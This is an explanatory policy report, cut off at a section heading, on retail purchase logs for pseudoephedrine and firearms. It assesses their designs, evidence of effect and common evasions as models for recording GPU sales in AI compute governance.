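# Retail purchase logs for cold medicine, firearms and explosive chemicals as models for GPU sales records

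## What a purchase log is and why GPUs raise the question

A purchase log is a record that a seller must keep of who bought a regulated product, what they bought, how much of it and when. Several governments require such logs for cold medicine that can be turned into methamphetamine, for firearms, and for chemicals or fertilizer that can be used in a bomb. Most customers buy these goods for ordinary reasons, but a few buy them to do harm. Since 2023 researchers have proposed similar records for graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that developers use to train and run AI systems. The older logs are a natural source of designs that might work for GPUs and of evidence about how such designs fail.

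Products of this kind are dual-use goods, meaning they have an ordinary lawful use but can also serve a harmful one. Export-control lawyers often use the term more narrowly, for civilian goods with a military application. GPUs fit both senses. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo et al., 2026), the United States restricts exports of its chips to constrain the military and commercial systems of potential adversaries.

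Medicine and fertilizer are used up when someone makes a drug or a bomb from them, but a GPU's owner still has it after using it and can sell it. A GPU also does the same kind of arithmetic for a game, a hospital's image software or a weapons program. An official can therefore learn very little from a single purchase, and needs to know how many GPUs one buyer collects, who that buyer is, and where the chips go next.

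### Consumer and data center GPUs

A GPU does many simple calculations at the same time. Engineers developed it to draw images on a screen, but around 2010 to 2012 researchers began using GPUs to train neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) credits this switch with letting AI systems grow large enough to be called "deep", as in "deep learning".

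A consumer GPU is a graphics card that ordinary shops sell, mainly for games and creative work. A data center GPU is a chip for servers, and manufacturers and distributors sell it mostly to businesses. Nvidia's H100, a data center GPU from 2022, has become the unit in which researchers count computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database of chip shipments, uses this conversion:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ the same figure for an H100)

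A Google TPUv7 chip can do about 2.3 times as many such operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. These figures come from specification sheets, and real performance can fall well short of them, for instance when a chip has to wait for data from memory.

The price gap between consumer and data center GPUs is larger than the speed gap. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) report written before OpenAI released GPT-5, put the price of a high-end consumer card at less than a tenth of a data center GPU's. The consumer card offered three to six times as much theoretical performance per dollar. The report estimated that data center GPUs would still train large models about three times faster in 2025.

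Despite the low prices of gaming cards, AI companies face several obstacles to using them in data centers. Nvidia's licence for its consumer driver, the software that lets a computer use the card, forbids it. The cards are also the wrong shape for servers, and Nvidia has artificially limited the AI performance of some of them. IAPS judged that a buyer with good engineers could manage these obstacles.

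The legal line between data center chips and gaming cards is even less clear. US export rules have long distinguished chips by whether they are "designed or marketed" for data centers, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary of the November 2026 export rule, still uses that phrase. Marketing is a poor guide to what a chip can do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calculates that 100 high-end gaming GPUs have the same computing power as 33 H100s of the same period. Any rule that applies from a few dozen data center chips upward therefore has to address gaming cards too, or buyers can work out what it would cost to avoid the rule by using gaming cards instead.

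### Why officials and researchers want the records

Export control is the older reason to consider logging GPU sales. According to Morrison Foerster, US policy since 2022 has aimed to keep companies headquartered in China from getting the computing power to build the most advanced AI models, for both military and civilian purposes. In November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) extended its chip controls to customers who rent the chips remotely. An export ban applies at the border, but smugglers can start by buying chips lawfully inside the United States. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that smuggled chips may lack the formal records investigators would need to trace them. A log of the original sale would give investigators a starting point.

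The newer reason is a set of rules on large training runs, the long computations that produce a model. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists the main ones. The EU's AI Act requires safety evaluations of general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. California's SB 53 imposes transparency and incident reporting requirements on developers whose training runs exceed 10^26 operations. A US executive order required reports on runs above 10^26 operations from October 2023 until President Trump rescinded it in January 2025.

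Chips are easier to count from outside a building than operations, and a number of operations can be converted into a number of chips. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that a run of 10^27 operations would occupy roughly 20,000 H100s for two years. A regulator who knows who holds that many H100s therefore knows who could be doing such a run, and without that knowledge must rely on developers to come forward. Sastry and colleagues base their general case for governing AI through hardware on how chips differ from data, algorithms and trained models. Anyone can copy those, whereas chips are physical objects that a few firms make, officials can count, and a seller can decline to hand over.

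Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give more specific uses for a list of chips and their owners. They describe a future international system in which chips carry built-in enforcement hardware. Inspectors would need the list to find chips and check them for tampering. Governments would need it to identify who was responsible for a violation, and to notice when an owner is stockpiling chips that lack the hardware. Barnett adds that, as a precaution, a government that might one day want to restrain AI development should find out now where the chips are, because it may not be able to later.

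This is not yet an argument for recording buyers' names at electronics shops. Sastry and colleagues themselves advise excluding small-scale computing from any such regime, partly to protect personal privacy.

### Why shop sales matter at all

Most AI computing power is not sold at retail. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. An official who wants to know about those chips can write to the five companies. The 71% is a share of data center hardware only, because Epoch AI leaves gaming cards out of its Nvidia figures.

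*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the company that owned them. Epoch AI could not do so for the other 4.5 million, of which about 1.1 million belonged to Chinese owners as a group and about 3.4 million to a mix of smaller firms and unknown holders. These figures come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* dataset, which does not count chips smuggled into China.

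The smaller such holdings are, the harder they are to find afterwards. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that satellites can identify. At 1,000, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or supermarket. At 100, the whole installation fits in a 12-meter container and draws about as much power as a mid-size business, of which there are millions.

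Parshall is more optimistic about power data. A site with only 16 H100s would draw about 26 kilowatts with cooling, some 20 times as much as the average American household, and would draw it day and night, which few commercial buildings do. A site on its own meter would therefore stand out, but inspectors would have to visit in person to find one behind the meter of a much larger user. In many of the scenarios, they would need to make about as many visits as US workplace-safety inspectors make now, around 30,000 a year. This approach assumes that utilities hand over the data, a legal question that Parshall sets aside, and an unusual electricity bill does not identify who bought the chips. Parshall also does not try to find sites with fewer than 16 H100s. That many H100s correspond to about 48 gaming cards on the ratio that Baker and colleagues give, so someone with ten cards in a spare room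 is below the minimum.

A sale does not have this problem, because however small the order, somebody hands over the goods and can write down who took them. Koopmanschap and Barten find no particular size of holding at which tracking new chips from the factory stops working, and Barnett judges such tracking considerably easier than finding chips that sellers have already distributed. Both sources discuss data center chips, which come from a few factories, while consumer cards go through far more hands.

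Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, but Barnett observes that a handful can run the finished model. Small owners would therefore matter a good deal if a developer ever released a dangerous model.

Aarne and Petrie nonetheless think governments could exempt consumer GPUs. No one could realistically recall the cards already in people's homes, so limits on new sales would do little to stop a malicious user who needs only a few. They argue that a large buyer would attract attention, and that there are probably too few cards in existence for a serious stockpile. IAPS, however, estimated that a well-funded Chinese effort could gather hundreds of thousands or even millions of consumer GPUs over ten years, though these would provide perhaps a fifth or less of the computing power from China's own chips.

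Even the case for exemption depends on some record-keeping. Aarne and Petrie suggest that governments might ask distributors to show that a random sample of their cards went to ordinary consumers, which they can do only if someone recorded the sales. Together, these arguments support recording bulk purchases much more strongly than recording every gamer's single card.

### The six parts of a purchase log

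Whoever writes a record-keeping rule has to make six separate choices, and two logs that look alike at the counter can differ in all the other choices.

| Part | What the rule must settle | A light version | A heavy version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Which products count, and from what quantity | A few products, bulk orders only | Every unit of a broad category |
| Identification | How the seller establishes who is buying | The buyer gives a name | The seller checks an identity document against a database |
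| Location | Where the record sits | Dispersed records: each seller keeps its own | A central registry: one searchable database, usually in government hands |
| Trigger | What makes somebody act | A police request after a crime | An automatic refusal at a legal limit |
| Access | Who may search the record, and on what grounds | An officer with a warrant, for one case | Any agency, for any purpose |
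| Retention period | How long the record must or may last | Months | Indefinitely |

An imaginary rule on rat poison shows how the parts fit together. The rule covers strong poisons in tubs of a kilogram or more. When a cashier at a farm shop scans a farmer's two-kilogram tub, the till prompts for identification. If the farmer had chosen a small box instead, the rule would not have applied, and the only record of the sale would have been a receipt.

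The farmer shows a driving licence. The cashier checks the photograph against the farmer's face and types in the name and licence number. The till adds the date, product and quantity, and saves the record on the shop's own computer. Under this rule, nobody reads the record unless the police request it in writing.

Seven months later, several dogs in the district die of poisoning. A detective sends a signed request to each of the four shops that stock the product, because the rule gives access only to an officer investigating a named offence. The manager of the farm shop prints eleven entries from the log, including the farmer's. The shop keeps each entry for a year, so if the dogs had died the following winter, the manager would already have deleted the farmer's.

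The same example also shows the standard ways around a log. A poisoner could buy one tub at each of the four shops. This is called split buying, and no shop would notice it because each sees only its own file. Only pooling, which means combining the sellers' records so that someone can search them together, would reveal the total. The poisoner could also send a cousin, whose genuine licence would go into the file. This is called a straw purchase, and a longer retention period or a bigger database would not help, because the record identifies only the person at the till.

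### Blocking a sale, raising an alarm, reconstructing it later

Much argument about purchase logs runs together three purposes that need different machinery.

To block a sale, the seller must know whether to refuse it before the customer leaves. That requires a rule a computer can apply, such as a maximum quantity per person per month or a list of forbidden buyers. Enforcing a limit across shops also requires a stop-sale system, a shared database that checks each purchase and alerts the seller if it must be refused. Such a system applies the rule quickly and impartially, but it cannot detect anything the rule does not cover, such as a customer who buys just under the limit every month.

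An alarm depends on the seller's judgement. If a purchase makes no sense, for example because a customer wants a large amount of a product and can't explain what it is for, the seller sends the authorities a suspicious-transaction report. The sale may still go ahead. Nobody has to keep a record of every innocent customer, but sellers need some idea of what a normal order looks like, and an official has to read the reports. An online shop that doesn't talk to its customers has less information to judge by.

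Reconstruction starts with a crime or a recovered object, and investigators work backwards from there. If the product has a serial number, they can run a trace, which follows that item from its maker to its first retail buyer. Dispersed records are enough for reconstruction if sellers keep them long enough and can find them. Reconstruction does not stop anyone at the time of sale, except by discouraging buyers who don't want their names on file.

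Real systems mix the three, though cold-medicine logs lean towards blocking, the rules on explosive chemicals towards alarms, and gun dealers' records towards reconstruction. It is easy to fault a log for failing at a job it wasn't designed to do. For example, a dealer's paper file will not stop a second purchase across town, and a stop-sale database without serial numbers cannot be used to trace where a particular item came from.

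The reasons for wanting GPU records fall into the same categories. Refusing a buyer on an export blacklist is blocking. Noticing a stockpile requires an alarm, and probably pooling records across shops, since a careful buyer will use several. Working out how a smuggled chip left the country is reconstruction, which needs serial numbers. Blocking by quantity would also require someone to decide how many GPUs are too many for one person, which is difficult because a small film studio and a small smuggler might place the same order.

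A purchase log records who first bought a chip, but a regulator of training runs wants to know who has it now, and a single resale can change that. Keeping the record current would require owners to report every transfer and disposal, as in the chip registries that Rahman discusses, or inspectors to check in person. Aarne and Petrie propose random visits to confirm that the registered owner still has the chip.

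## The pseudoephedrine database that can stop a sale

Pseudoephedrine is a decongestant in cold and allergy medicines. Its molecule differs from methamphetamine's by a single oxygen atom, and people who make methamphetamine in small home labs in the United States start from the tablets. Until 2004, a customer in most of the country could take a box off an open shelf. Today most American pharmacies check each buyer against a shared database before selling a box.

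*Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) describes how Congress first tried to control pseudoephedrine further up the supply chain. A 1988 law regulated the bulk powder but not finished medicines. A 1996 law tightened the rules on larger sales of medicines but exempted blister packs, and a 2000 law lowered the threshold to 9 grams while keeping the exemption. After each law, methamphetamine producers switched to sources that were still unregulated, and eventually to cold medicine sold in stores.

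Police forces reported over 24,000 methamphetamine lab incidents in 2004, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Drug Control* (2013). Incidents include working labs, dump sites, and finds of chemicals or glassware. That year Oklahoma became the first state to require pharmacies to check photo ID, keep pseudoephedrine medicine behind the counter and log every sale. By November 2005, more than 30 states had passed their own laws. The Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act, signed in March 2006, set minimum national requirements.

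### What the Act requires at the counter

The federal rules appear in eCFR's *Retail Sale of Scheduled Listed Chemical Products* (2006), the government's online code of regulations. A shop must keep the medicine behind the counter or in a locked cabinet and hand it directly to the buyer. The buyer shows a government photo ID and signs the logbook. Each entry contains:

- the name of the product and the quantity sold
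- the buyer's name and address
- the date and time of the sale

The shop must keep the entry for at least two years, and the rule sets no maximum. The only exemption is for a single package with no more than 60 milligrams of pseudoephedrine. Police and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) may see the log, but nobody may use it except to enforce the drug-control statute or run a product recall. A buyer who gives false information risks up to five years in prison, and a notice beside the signature line must mention this.

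Under the Act, a shop may not sell anyone more than 3.6 grams in a day, and a buyer may not purchase more than 9 grams in 30 days. The Washington State Department of Health therefore calls the first a sales limit and the second a ban on purchases. The only sellers with a monthly cap under the federal rules are those who sell by mail or from a mobile stall, and their cap is 7.5 grams.

Congress set a monthly limit that no ordinary shop could enforce with a paper logbook, because the book did not record purchases at other shops. A pharmacist could use the book to check only the daily limit.

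Paper logbooks were common at first, and DEA's *Implementation of the Methamphetamine Production Prevention Act of 2008* (2011) says they had to be bound. The 2008 law made electronic logs easier to run by letting shops scan barcodes and capture signatures on a screen. But a single shop's electronic log, like a paper one, still didn't show purchases made at other shops.

### One sale, step by step

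The National Precursor Log Exchange (NPLEx) connects the shops' logs. According to Pharmacy Times, Kentucky first tested the system in 2005, and it launched in November 2009, when Kentucky, Illinois and Louisiana signed up. The National Association of Drug Diversion Investigators, a nonprofit, administers it, and the medicines' manufacturers pay for it. CHPA (2025), the manufacturers' trade association, says 38 states now require pharmacies to use it. Equifax, which operates the system, estimates on its page *NPLEx* that the system records 80% of the country's pseudoephedrine sales, more than 120,000 a day.

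Mississippi has one of the more detailed statutes, which the Mississippi Board of Pharmacy's *Sale or distribution of products containing limited quantities of pseudoephedrine or ephedrine* (2025) reproduces. A sale under the statute goes as follows.

1. A customer asks for a box. The customer must be at least 18 and show a valid driving licence, state identity card, military card or passport.
2. Before completing the sale, the clerk sends NPLEx the customer's name, address and date of birth, the type of document and who issued it, the date and time, the product, and the number of grams.
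3. NPLEx finds earlier purchases by the same customer, adds the new one, and compares the total with the legal limits.
4. If the total is within the limits, the customer signs the log and takes the box. If it is over, the clerk sees a stop-sale alert and must refuse.
5. A clerk who reasonably fears imminent physical harm can override the alert and hand over the box. NPLEx records every override.

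Paper logs could not provide the third step. Acquisto, a senior vice president at Appriss, which then ran NPLEx, told Oregon's legislature in written testimony that the system compared each request with purchases from every retailer in 36 states and answered in less than a second. Acquisto called the answer a recommendation to the pharmacy, but state law makes it binding. The North Carolina General Assembly's *Electronic record keeping* (2011), for example, forbids the seller to complete a sale after an alert.

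The check for one customer amounts to two sums:

grams already bought today + grams requested ≤ 3.6

grams bought in the previous 29 days and today + grams requested ≤ 9

Suppose a customer buys boxes containing 2.4 grams of pseudoephedrine each in two neighboring states that both apply the federal limits. The daily limit allows only one box, because two would contain 4.8 grams.

| Date | Shop | Grams already in the 30-day window | Total if sold | Answer |
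|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1 | A | 0 | 2.4 | Sold |
| March 8 | B | 2.4 | 4.8 | Sold |
| March 15 | C, across the state line | 4.8 | 7.2 | Sold |
| March 20 | D | 7.2 | 9.6 | Refused |
| March 31 | D | 4.8 | 7.2 | Sold |

By March 31, the first purchase is no longer in the window, and the refused box never counted toward the limit. If the shops had kept separate paper logs, shop D would have sold the box on March 20.

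If the network fails, a Mississippi pharmacy keeps a temporary written log, so sales are still recorded even though they can't be checked. A customer who thinks a refusal is wrong can contact a support center. NPLEx also blocks sales for reasons unrelated to quantity. GAO gives the buyer's age and a previous conviction for making methamphetamine as examples.

Police can use the same records without visiting a shop. North Carolina's state investigators receive a copy every week and have access to a live portal. Officers can also put a person on a watch list. A Tennessee task force listed a man it already suspected, received an email when he next bought pseudoephedrine, and established that he had sold it to a methamphetamine producer in Mississippi.

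### Labs closed, then came back

The first restrictions seem to have worked, at least against meth labs. Lab incidents nationwide fell from 24,155 in 2004 to 6,951 in 2007, and officials told GAO that the sales limits were the main cause.

A national fall on its own is weak evidence, since the police could have changed their priorities or the drug market could have shifted. Dobkin and colleagues therefore used the fact that 35 states brought in restrictions at different times between 2004 and 2006. They compared the change in states that had just acted with the change over the same months in states that had not. Their basic model was:

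Y(s,t) = β × OTC(s,t) + α(s) + γ(t) + error

Y is the number of labs that police discovered in state s in month t. OTC is 0 before the state's restriction on over-the-counter sales and 1 afterwards. α accounts for permanent differences between states, and γ accounts for anything that affected the whole country in a given month, so β is the effect of the law. The regression also includes a separate trend for each state.

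Dobkin and colleagues found about five fewer labs per state per month, a 36% drop from an average of 13.9. The number of medium-sized labs, which could make two to eight ounces at a time, fell by 54%, and the number of the smallest labs fell by 32%. The estimated 22% fall in the number of the largest labs was not statistically significant. Weighting labs by size, they estimated that production capacity fell by about 26%.

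The lab data include only labs that the police found. Some forces had begun visiting people whose names kept appearing in logbooks, which would have made each remaining lab easier to find, so the true fall may have been larger. A more important limit for judging purchase logs is that the states adopted quantity caps, ID checks, locked cabinets and logbooks at nearly the same time. The 36% figure is their combined effect and doesn't show how much the logbooks contributed. The data also stop in March 2008, before NPLEx existed.

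By then the count was rising again. The table shows GAO's figures for the country, for the three states that had used electronic tracking the longest, and for three states discussed below.

| | 2004 | 2007 | 2010 | 2011 | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 24,155 | 6,951 | 15,314 | 13,530 | Federal Act from 2006 |
| Kentucky | 622 | 310 | 1,359 | 1,758 | Electronic tracking from 2008 |
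| Oklahoma | 914 | 114 | 880 | 1,006 | Electronic tracking from 2006 |
| Tennessee | 2,369 | 603 | 2,153 | 2,326 | Electronic tracking from 2006 |
| Oregon | 632 | 43 | 21 | 11 | Prescription from July 2006 |
| Washington | 962 | 240 | 46 | 33 | NPLEx from October 2011 |
| Mississippi | 561 | 182 | 937 | 321 | Prescription from July 2010 |

The national figure for 2011 is probably too low. Police had to report a lab only if they used DEA money to clean it up, and that money ran out for much of the year.

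GAO concluded that electronic tracking helped to enforce the purchase limits but had not reduced lab incidents. The second finding rests on before-and-after counts in three states, without a comparison group. States with a serious lab problem were presumably the most eager to adopt tracking, and their counts might have risen even more without it. Still, between 2007 and 2010 incidents roughly doubled nationally and more than tripled in each of the three tracking states, which would not have happened if tracking had cut off the labs' supply.

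### Getting past a limit that works

NPLEx adds up purchases by identity, so it stops one person from splitting a large purchase among several shops, but it doesn't stop a group from splitting the purchase among its members. If the customer in the table recruits nine friends and all ten buy three boxes in a month, the group collects 72 grams, and each of the 30 sales appears legal in NPLEx.

This second kind of split buying, or smurfing, became a business. GAO lists students, homeless people and elderly people among the recruits. A box that cost $7 or less in the pharmacy resold for $30 to $100, and brokers passed some of the supply to Mexican trafficking organizations with large labs in California.

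With false IDs, a ring can buy more through each recruit, or do without recruits altogether. In 2012 police in Tennessee uncovered a ring of at least eight people who had used more than 70 false IDs over nine months to buy over 664 grams of pseudoephedrine. They had bought the maximum on every ID. The tracking system had blocked only one transaction, for 2.4 grams. A routine traffic stop exposed the ring. Prosecutors elsewhere had become wary of the database because of false IDs, and preferred to have an eyewitness or surveillance before they brought charges.

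The limit also became less relevant as production methods changed. Around 2007, a simpler method spread that made small batches of the drug from less pseudoephedrine. Of the labs seized from 2008 to 2011 whose capacity police recorded, more than 87% could make less than two ounces. Someone producing for personal use might need few or no helpers. The limit legislators chose had separated patients from producers in 2005, but the amount a producer needed then became closer to what a patient would buy.

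The pooled records could still expose a group of buyers working together, for instance if ten customers repeatedly visit the same shops within minutes of each other. Equifax advertises tools for finding such rings. But some of the officers GAO interviewed did not search the database for suspects. They found labs through informants, hotlines and traffic stops, then used NPLEx to estimate how much a suspect had bought and to identify shops that might have video.

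Automatic refusal made some investigations harder. Indiana and Tennessee had used systems that recorded excess purchases without preventing them. A buyer who exceeded the limit had committed an offense, and police could use that offense to obtain a search warrant. Once NPLEx began blocking these sales, buyers stayed within the law and no longer stood out. Officials in both states told GAO that cases then took longer. A designer of a purchase log may have to choose between blocking a sale and gathering the evidence it would have provided.

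### Prescription-only rules in Oregon and Mississippi

Oregon and Mississippi concluded that no over-the-counter limit would work and required a prescription for pseudoephedrine, Oregon from July 2006 and Mississippi from July 2010. In Missouri, 63 cities and counties passed their own prescription requirements. Under these rules, a ring of recruited buyers would have to get past a doctor as well as a pharmacist.

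Oregon's count fell to 11 incidents in 2011, and GAO's statistical model attributed a drop of more than 90% to the prescription rule. There are two reasons to doubt that estimate. Incidents had already fallen by 63% between 2004 and 2005, before the rule, and every neighboring state also had a large decline from 2005 to 2011, from 76% in California to 94% in Washington, without requiring prescriptions. Reason, a libertarian magazine, reports that Chris Stomberg and Arun Sharma made the same two points in a study for the Cascade Policy Institute, an Oregon think tank. GAO also compared Oregon with a weighted mixture of other states. This test also suggested that the rule reduced incidents, but the mixture matched Oregon's earlier history too poorly to estimate by how much.

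Mississippi is a better test because it acted four years after the federal law, when its labs were multiplying. In *Is Mississippi's prescription-only precursor control law a prescription to decrease the production*, Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker (2015) compared the state with a "synthetic Mississippi", a weighted average of other places chosen by an algorithm to resemble the state before the change. After the rule, police seized 766 small labs in Mississippi, 77% fewer than the 3,403 estimated for the synthetic one. The researchers then repeated the analysis for each of the other states as if it had passed the law. None of these placebo tests showed as large an effect, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

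Almost half of the weight in the synthetic state came from Kentucky and Tennessee, which both used electronic tracking. The study therefore largely compares a prescription rule with a tracking system, and it finds the prescription rule much more effective. But the 77% may be too high. According to GAO, incidents also fell by more than half between 2009 and 2011 in Alabama, Arkansas and Louisiana, which border Mississippi and did not have its rule, compared with about two-thirds in Mississippi. Some of that regional fall probably reflects the missing cleanup money, and Arkansas had tightened its law in 2011. Another quarter of the synthetic state's weight came from the District of Columbia, where police reported three lab incidents in ten years.

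People with Mississippi IDs also made over 172,000 purchases in neighboring states that used NPLEx during the period GAO examined, though some were surely to treat colds. Alabama and Arkansas responded with laws that in effect required Mississippi residents to have a prescription there too.

Ordinary patients bore part of the burden. Recorded sales and prescriptions in Mississippi fell from about 749,000 units in 2009 to 191,000 in 2011, not counting over-the-counter sales at Walmart. GAO could not determine how much of the drop came from reduced diversion and how much came from patients who went without or bought something else.

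In 2021 Mississippi again allowed sales without a prescription, on condition that pharmacies use NPLEx. Citeline's *Pseudoephedrine Tide Turns* reported that Oregon was then considering the same change. Mississippi now limits purchases to 3.6 grams a day and 7.2 grams in 30 days, which is stricter than the federal monthly limit, and the statute expires in July 2029 unless legislators renew it. Mississippi had the best evidence for requiring prescriptions, and the tracking system it returned to had performed worse against labs. Its decision is easier to understand if home labs were no longer the main source of methamphetamine.

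### Imported methamphetamine

Closing every home lab would have left most of the methamphetamine supply in place, because home labs had never been the main source. The DEA estimated that labs able to make less than ten pounds at a time supplied 35% of the methamphetamine Americans consumed in 2004. By the time of GAO's report, the DEA put the share from Mexican trafficking organizations at about 80%.

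Dobkin and colleagues found no effect on users. The price stayed close to its earlier average of $49 a gram, with estimates of the change ranging from a fall of $1.83 to a rise of $2.89, none statistically significant. Purity, if anything, rose slightly. The share of positive results in workplace drug tests and hospital records did not change measurably, and neither did drug arrests. Cunningham and colleagues likewise found that Mississippi's prescription rule had no effect on price. If either policy had made the drug scarce, the price should have risen.

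D'Este (2015), in *Drugs and Crime in the US*, used county-level records and found a similar fall in labs, 37%, but also 8% to 16% less property and violent crime. In a later version of the paper, D'Este inferred that methamphetamine use had dropped by 30% to 35%. Dobkin and colleagues' measures of use have gaps, since the workplace tests end in April 2006, too early to follow the states that acted last, and hospital patients are an unusual group. Still, a 30% to 35% drop in use is hard to reconcile with an unchanged price unless demand happened to fall at the same time as supply. The evidence that labs declined is much firmer than the evidence on whether use did.

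Restricting the chemical can affect users if producers have no other source. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) studied a federal action against suppliers of methamphetamine ingredients in 1995. The price of methamphetamine tripled, its purity fell from 90% to 20%, and amphetamine-related hospital admissions halved. The effect was temporary, with a shortage that lasted some months. The retail limits a decade later removed one source but left a larger one open.

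Foreign producers can also make methamphetamine without pseudoephedrine, using an older method known as P-2-P. When GAO wrote, this method typically gave a drug half as potent, and police had found it in only 26 of the American labs they seized from 2008 to 2011. But Mexico restricted pseudoephedrine imports in 2008 and 2009, which gave producers there a strong reason to use something else. Even a complete log of American cold-medicine sales would contain no trace of methamphetamine made abroad from other chemicals.

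The fall in home labs still reduced harm, even if the same number of people went on using the drug, because labs burn and poison the people around them. GAO cites over 21,000 children whom police recorded as affected from 2002 to 2011, and Tennessee alone spent about $70 million on foster care for children it removed from lab homes over five years.

### What a blocked sale measures

NPLEx's supporters most often quote the number of sales it has stopped. CHPA says that in 2024 the system blocked nearly 2 million boxes containing more than 5 million grams of pseudoephedrine. Mass Market Retailers' *Kentucky expands access to OTC medications with PSE* gives the same rounded totals for 2023, so they are better treated as rough estimates of scale than as exact counts for either year. In 2011, when 11 states took part, the system blocked about 435,000 purchases and allowed 15.5 million, or about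 one blocked for every 36 allowed.

These numbers show that the software applies the limit, but they do not measure how much methamphetamine it prevented. A refused customer may come back when an earlier purchase drops out of the 30-day window, as in the March example, or send someone else the same afternoon. Someone who tries three shops in a row can produce three refusals for one box. Some refused customers are parents with several sick children who have lost count of their purchases. CHPA's description of the blocked medicine as kept from "potential criminals" covers all of these customers.

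Changes in the count can also be misleading. It grows when more states join, and it would fall to zero if the limit deterred everyone or if every smuggler learned to stay just below it. *Evaluation of pseudoephedrine pharmacy sales before and after mandatory recording requirements*, a study of Western Australia, reports a similarly ambiguous fall in refusals after pharmacies there had to use a real-time log. Illicit buyers might have become afraid of being caught, or customers might have switched to other cold remedies.

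Total sales are no easier to interpret. According to DEA's *DRQ Chemical Conference Presentation*, the agency's estimate of how much pseudoephedrine the United States needs for sale fell by 64% between 2008 and 2025. Less diversion would lower that estimate, but so would patients giving up the drug because they don't want to show ID. At least one government, New South Wales, no longer requires pharmacists to record these sales (O'Donoghue, *Legislation changes requirements for pharmacists*, 2026).

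The blocked-sales count for the Tennessee ring would have been one transaction of 2.4 grams, while the ring bought more than 664 grams of pseudoephedrine.

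## Firearm records that stay with the dealer

Every licensed gun dealer in the United States must record who buys each gun, and Congress has forbidden federal agencies to combine those records into a list of gun owners. Each dealer keeps its own files, and officials ask about a particular gun after police have found it. Unlike NPLEx, these files mainly help officials reconstruct a sale, often years later.

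The system dates from the Gun Control Act of 1968, which requires anyone in the business of making, importing or selling guns to hold a federal licence. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) enforces the Act. ATF's proposed rule *Firearm Records Retention Periods* (2026) reports 128,960 active licensees in fiscal 2024, including makers, importers and collectors as well as shops.

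### What the dealer writes down

A dealer keeps two main records. The first is a book of acquisitions and dispositions, which has a line for every gun that comes in. Each line gives the maker, model and serial number, and the dealer later adds when the gun left and who took it. The second is Form 4473, the federal Firearms Transaction Record, which the buyer and dealer fill out for each sale to someone without a licence. Schlangen (2026), in *Congress Banned a Gun Registry; AI Inference May Render the Prohibition Obsolete*, lists the form's main contents as the buyer's name, address and date of birth, and the gun's description and serial number.

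Before handing over the gun, the dealer must also request a background check. The FBI looks for anything that bars the buyer from owning a gun, such as a felony conviction, and tells the dealer whether to go ahead. If it approves the sale, the FBI must destroy the buyer's identifying details within 24 hours, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Federal Gun Registry Prohibitions and ATF Record Retention Requirements* (2024). After that, the buyer's name normally remains only in the dealer's own files, on the form and in the book, so the government has no list of the buyers it approved.

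Dealers do have to report one kind of lawful purchase straight away. If someone buys two or more handguns from the same dealer within five consecutive business days, the dealer must notify ATF, though the sale still goes ahead. ATF's *National Tracing Center Fact Sheet* (2025) describes how staff compare these reports with guns that police later recover, looking for buyers who supply criminals. But the rule counts each dealer's sales separately, so someone who wants five pistols can buy one at each of five shops without triggering a report. Buyers of cold medicine could split their purchases in the same way when stores kept paper logbooks.

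In 2011 ATF extended the reports to certain semiautomatic rifles, ordering dealers in Arizona, California, New Mexico and Texas to report anyone who bought two or more within five business days. The National Shooting Sports Foundation, the gun industry's trade association, sued, arguing that ATF lacked the authority and was building a registry. In *NSSF v. Jones* (2013), the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for ATF. The judges reasoned that the order covered so few dealers and sales that it did not come close to creating a national registry. Two other federal appeals courts later upheld the same order.

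### The ban on a federal registry

The Firearms Owners' Protection Act of 1986 amended federal law to bar any new rule that establishes "any system of registration of firearms, firearms owners, or firearms transactions or dispositions" or makes dealers send the records they must keep to a government facility. The prohibition, now in section 926(a) of title 18 of the US Code, still allows ATF to ask what happened to a particular gun in a criminal investigation.

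The law does not ban every kind of electronic database of firearms, although news reports sometimes describe it that way, as *ATF handcuffed by archaic records system* (Mone, 2023) does. Under a separate law from 1934, ATF openly keeps a searchable central register of one small class of weapons, which covers privately held machine guns, silencers and short-barreled shotguns.

For ordinary guns, Congress has reinforced the 1986 ban by refusing to pay for certain activities. It renewed most of these limits year by year and then made them permanent in the spending law for fiscal 2012:

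- ATF may not spend money on consolidating or centralizing dealers' records. This limit goes back to fiscal 1979, after the Carter administration proposed that dealers report their sales every quarter.
- ATF may not electronically retrieve the records of closed dealers by name or by any personal identification code.
- The FBI may not run a background-check system that keeps an approved buyer's details for more than 24 hours.

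The Tiahrt Amendment adds limits on the use and sharing of trace data. Shooting News Weekly's *Trust But Verify* explains that ATF may generally release the data only to police and prosecutors who are investigating crimes. According to Legis1, the amendment also stops ATF from requiring dealers to count their stock, which would be the obvious way to notice that a gun had left a shop without a record.

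The 24-hour rule is stricter than a court had required. In *NRA v. Reno* (2000), the National Rifle Association challenged the government's practice of keeping background-check records for six months to audit the system. The appeals court allowed it because six months of records were not comprehensive enough to count as a registry. Starting in fiscal 2004, Congress cut the period to 24 hours.

### Tracing one pistol

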